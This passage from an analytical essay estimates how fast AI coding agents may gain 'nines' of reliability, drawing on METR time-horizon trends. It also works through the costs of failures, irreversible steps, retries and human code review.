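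Astra's success at new games does not make it reliable at engineering. MindStudio puts its score at about 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long, messy command-line work, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. Much of that work uses well-known tools, so novelty is unlikely to be the main cause of failure. An agent that learns new rules quickly can still lose track of a long job or stop before checking the result.

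Neither benchmark measures how much more often an agent fails *because* a step is new, which the ceiling formula requires. Testers could measure this with matched pairs of tasks. One version would use a popular programming library, and the other would use an invented library with the same functions, different names and rules, and complete documentation. Both versions would have the same goal and hidden tests, and skilled people who knew neither library would need about the same time for each. Any remaining difference in the agent's success rate would be a fair estimate of the effect of novelty.

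Such a test would need many pairs of tasks when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 760 independent tasks of each version. A program could generate that many small tasks, but they would have to differ in more than their names. Otherwise the agent would learn the invented library's conventions from the first few tasks, and the rest would no longer be unfamiliar.

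## Whether several nines are within reach, and what task lengths they would allow

If an agent fails at a constant rate and succeeds on 99% of tasks that take a human one hour, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. Each additional nine of reliability on one-hour tasks makes the horizon at every success rate ten times as long.

| Success per hour of human work | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
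|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours | 6 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 99% | 69 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 693 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 99.99% | 6,930 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |

A working year has about 2,000 hours, so the 50% horizon in the last row is roughly three and a half years of one person's work. The same agent would finish 100-hour tasks, or two and a half weeks of work, 99% of the time. If the failure rate fell with task length, the 99% horizons would be shorter for the same 50% horizon. A few unfamiliar steps could also cap the success rate.

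Perhaps few software tasks are long enough to need the last row. Cotra argues that longer human tasks are easier to divide. A team can split a month's work into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, but can't split the debugging of one failing test. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see the whole might itself take two months. The planning agent would then have to do a task of about 330 hours reliably, four times as long as the parts it hands out.

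### From a 40-hour task at 50% to a 40-hour task at 99%

METR's November update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports both figures from The Information. METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so the calculations below assume a 50% horizon of 40 hours. They give the date at which agents would reach a target if horizons keep doubling at this pace and the success curve keeps its shape.

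If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 40-hour half-life has a success rate of about 98.3% per hour and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. To finish 40-hour tasks 99% of the time, its failure rate would have to fall to 1/69 of its present level. That would take about 6.1 doublings of the horizon, or 22 months.

Under a Weibull curve, the number of doublings needed to bring a task from 50% success to success rate *s* is

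$$d = \frac{1}{k}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/s)}\right)$$

| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | Doublings, constant rate | Time at 3.6 months each | Doublings, *k* = 0.6 | Time at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 6 months | 2.7 | 10 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 months | 4.5 | 16 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 22 months | 10.2 | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 34 months | 15.7 | 57 months |
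| 99.99% | 12.8 | 46 months | 21.3 | 77 months |

Beyond 99%, each nine takes about another year if the failure rate is constant, and about 20 months if *k* is 0.6. With *k* at 0.6, an agent that reached 99% on 40-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 46,000 hours, or 23 working years. Nobody could measure such a horizon, and few tasks that long may exist, so the calculation is meaningful only as an estimate of how often agents would fail on 40-hour tasks.

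The assumed pace of progress affects the wait for 99% even more than the choice of curve. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, measured since GPT-2, the wait grows from 22 months to 39, or from 37 months to 66.

The starting point is uncertain too. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new test set are estimates. If they were consistently too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, each date would move by about four months. Starting from real work would make a larger difference. The curve through OpenAI's internal figures had a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 10 minutes, which is 4.2 doublings short of 40 hours. That would add 15 months if horizons grow as fast on real work as on METR's tasks.

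Some doublings of the horizon may also be harder than others. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes if its failure rate is constant, and 2 minutes if *k* is 0.6. Nguyen and Fithian found that length hardly affects difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, which is almost the same range. The 99% horizon could therefore rise quickly to half an hour and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the quick rise would overestimate later progress.

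### Whether each nine costs as much as the last

Many engineers doubt that agents will gain nines at any such pace. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used to work on self-driving cars at Tesla, says that "every single nine is the same amount of work." On this view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. The engineer Nikhil Mungel quotes Karpathy's remark in a guest article for VentureBeat and applies it to ten-step business workflows. A company that runs ten such workflows a day would see a failure about once a day if each step succeeded 99% of the time, every ten days at 99.9%, and every 3.3 months at 99.99%.

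Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same argument from experience with high-integrity software. Gorman expects the step from 90% to 99% reliability alone to be as hard as reaching 90%, though people who see a 90% reliable agent assume that the last 10% will take only a tenth of the time already spent.

But progress can be steady and fairly quick even if each nine takes equal effort. If horizons double at regular intervals and the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape, the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length also falls tenfold at regular intervals, once failures are rare. The exponential trend in horizons and Karpathy's rule then describe the same progress, one in task length and the other in failure rate. They conflict only if a nine takes far more than a year or two of progress at the current pace.

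The time needed to gain a nine varies between fields. METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, and at that rate a nine takes five and a half years. For software tasks, the time can be estimated from failures on one-hour tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies that it failed 26% of one-hour tasks if the failure rate is constant during a task. A 40-hour horizon implies 1.7%, so agents would have gained more than a nine in 15 months. If *k* is 0.6, failures would have fallen only from 34% to 7%, or about two thirds of a nine.

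Gorman also makes a stronger claim, that effort rises exponentially towards infinity as reliability approaches 100%. This doesn't follow from equal effort per nine. If every nine took the same effort, six nines would take only twice as much as three. Total effort would still have no upper limit, but it would grow slowly enough that a company could reach as many nines as it needed.

Whether the next nine is easy or impossible to reach depends on how the work can be checked. Extra votes added nines to the Towers of Hanoi moves at little cost, but extra model reviewers can't remove errors that all of them miss. Gorman's wall is real for work that only model reviewers can check, but it is much less of an obstacle where a computer can test each part against a known answer.

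### Whether agents are on track

In *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue for autonomous work in high-stakes settings. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to get there. They set the range this high because they assume the remaining failures are unpredictable. An agent that recognized and reported when it was likely to fail could be useful with fewer nines.

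The post explains how the view could be wrong. A straight-line projection of the study's reliability trend would bring agents to 100% in three years. The three researchers reject it because they, too, expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

However, their data don't test the claim about being on track, because 99.9% is a level of accuracy and the reliability score excludes accuracy. Slow progress in that score doesn't show how fast the failure rate on software tasks is falling.

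A reliability target also needs a task length. If the target is success per hour of human work, an agent at 98.3% needs 4.1 doublings to reach three nines and 10.8 to reach five, which would take 15 and 39 months at the recent pace and a constant rate. If the target is success on a 40-hour task, even three nines would take 34 months. Someone who expects the slower 196-day doubling, a low *k* and a gap between benchmarks and real work could reasonably expect these dates to be a decade away.

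### Whether 99% horizons follow the 50% trend

METR expects similar trends at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% trends resemble each other. Published figures for individual models allow a rough check. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed that METR's 80% horizon was 25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 20 minutes for the previous best models. The last column of the table below applies METR's logistic conversion to each pair of horizons.

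| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 38 s |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 19 s |

Over the year from the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. The implied 99% horizon fell by half, which, taken literally, means that the tasks agents can handle with two nines of reliability got shorter.

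That conclusion would be too strong. The table has only three models, METR changed its test set and fitting procedure before the last one, and a few failures on easy tasks can change the last column a lot. The success of METR's shared-slope curve gives METR's expectation some support but doesn't prove it, because a shared slope makes every horizon grow at the same rate by construction. The individual figures are evidence against it, and the 22-month calculation depends on METR being right.

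### How forecasts from the trend have done

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A work-week horizon of 40 hours in November puts the outcome near the top of that range. The March revision to over 100 hours now looks too high. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in November becomes only about 50 by the end of December, although the error bars on such long horizons are wide enough to include 100.

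A forecast of the 80% horizon erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario, included a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that this curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached 1 hour 10 minutes. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of more than three, in the same few months that another forecaster underestimated the 50% horizon. We would expect both errors if agents were improving at long tasks faster than they were becoming reliable on short ones.

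The overestimate is far larger on companies' own work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, and adds that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Even after a large correction for impossible tasks or for the choice of human timings, the scenario's horizon would still be much longer than the companies' internal ones.

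Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap in its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of the six lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that forecasters use to extend METR's horizons to models METR hasn't tested. Falling short of an employee standard is not the same as failing a test, and the result can't be converted into a number of nines, but it suggests that a horizon estimated from the index may be a poor guide to whether someone can use the work as it stands.

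Some expect progress to slow as reinforcement learning gets more expensive, but it could also speed up. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that halved the doubling time, 22 months would become 11. Google saw no comparable effect in its own research.

### When software work needs nines

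How many nines a task needs depends on what a failure costs. If *L* is the loss from one failure and *B* is the average loss per task that a company will accept, the highest acceptable failure rate is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose a company will accept an average loss of $100 per task. If a failure costs $1,000 in wasted time, a 90% success rate is enough. If a failure destroys records worth $1 million, the company needs 99.99%.

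Most steps in software work are easy to undo. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code and can try a change on a separate copy, so they can discard a bad one without anyone outside the team noticing. Deleting a customer's only copy of some data, sending a payment or publishing a password is harder to undo. Mungel recommends that agents read or make reversible changes by default and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

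This can greatly reduce the checking needed. Suppose an agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps, and 2 of the 200 steps in a task are irreversible. The agent has an 18% chance of making at least one error during the task, but only a 0.2% chance of making one at an irreversible step. If a person reviews those two steps and catches nine in ten of the errors there, the chance falls to 0.02%. The company then has close to four nines of reliability against irreversible harm, even though the agent has less than one nine on the whole task.

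The real figure would be worse, because an earlier mistake can make an irreversible step wrong. An agent that has misread which database is the test copy will confidently ask for permission to delete the real one, and the person approving the step needs enough information to catch the mistake. Mistakes can also become irreversible over time. A team can undo a rounding error in an invoicing program on the day it ships, but a year later the wrong invoices are in other companies' accounts.

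Other industries also reserve their strictest reliability targets for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention that aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while airlines tolerate far more delays and broken seats. Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish automation from augmentation, in which a person reviews what the agent produces. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a poor variable name is merely annoying, but nobody reviews the work of an agent that runs an industrial plant.

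People don't reach several nines on ordinary software work either. Gorman thinks 99.9% per step is far better than the vast majority of development teams have ever achieved, and people sometimes fail even trivial tasks. Software companies manage because they test, release changes gradually and reverse the bad ones. An agent could replace a programmer inside such a process with roughly the programmer's error rate, but to replace the whole process it would need the process's much lower error rate.

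### The cost of a finished task

Where failures are harmless and easy to recognize, an agent may need no nines at all. Suppose that for each hour of task length, an attempt costs *a* in computing and *r* in checking, and a person doing the work would cost *w*. On average, the agent needs 1/*S*(*t*) attempts to succeed once, so a finished task costs

$$C(t) = \frac{(a + r)\,t}{S(t)}$$

The person would cost *wt*. The agent is therefore cheaper whenever its success rate *S*(*t*) is above (*a* + *r*)/*w*.

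If computing costs $20, checking costs $15 and the person costs $100, the agent needs to succeed only 35% of the time to be cheaper than the person. At a constant failure rate and a 40-hour half-life, it would be cheaper for tasks of up to about 60 hours. If checking costs $60 instead, the agent has to succeed 80% of the time, and the limit drops to 13 hours. If checking costs as much as doing the work, no success rate is high enough.

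The formula treats attempts as independent, but agents often fail the same task every time, so a person has to take over after a few failed attempts. The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure. Each failure that checking misses adds the loss *L*, so several nines of reliability matter again when failures can go undetected.

Gorman reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. Programming teams have a point of least total effort, beyond which finding one more bug takes more effort than it saves. Gorman suspects that agents have one too, at a moderate task length with a person still checking the results. That seems right at today's prices, but the best length increases as half-lives grow and checking gets cheaper.

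### The burden of review

Companies are already running short of capacity to check work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, proposed code changes that the team has accepted. By April 2026, the average active developer's monthly count had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

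| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 times as many |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer to $856, or about $20 per pull request at the higher figure. Twelve minutes of review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour also costs $20, so human review can easily cost more than the tool.

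Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is encouraging evidence that a company can cut human review without a sudden rise in failures. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also a favorable case because it had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories.

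Open-source projects have less review where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automation, the rate was below 30%. It had been about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before coding agents, so part of the difference comes from the contributors themselves.

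Engineers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some who see human review as the bottleneck and others who want people accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first group, tells its agents that people must not review the code. Developers in the same research reported that larger and more numerous changes lead to fatigue, and then to shallow or skipped reviews. A tired reviewer who approves everything takes up time without making the code more reliable, so StrongDM's rule may sacrifice less reliability than it seems to, provided that strong tests replace the reviewer.

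Making more changes also raises the number of nines a company needs. If each change is as likely as before to cause an outage, 3.1 times as many changes cause 3.1 times as many outages. To keep the number of outages constant, the failure rate per change has to fall by about two thirds. At ten times the volume, the company needs one more nine.
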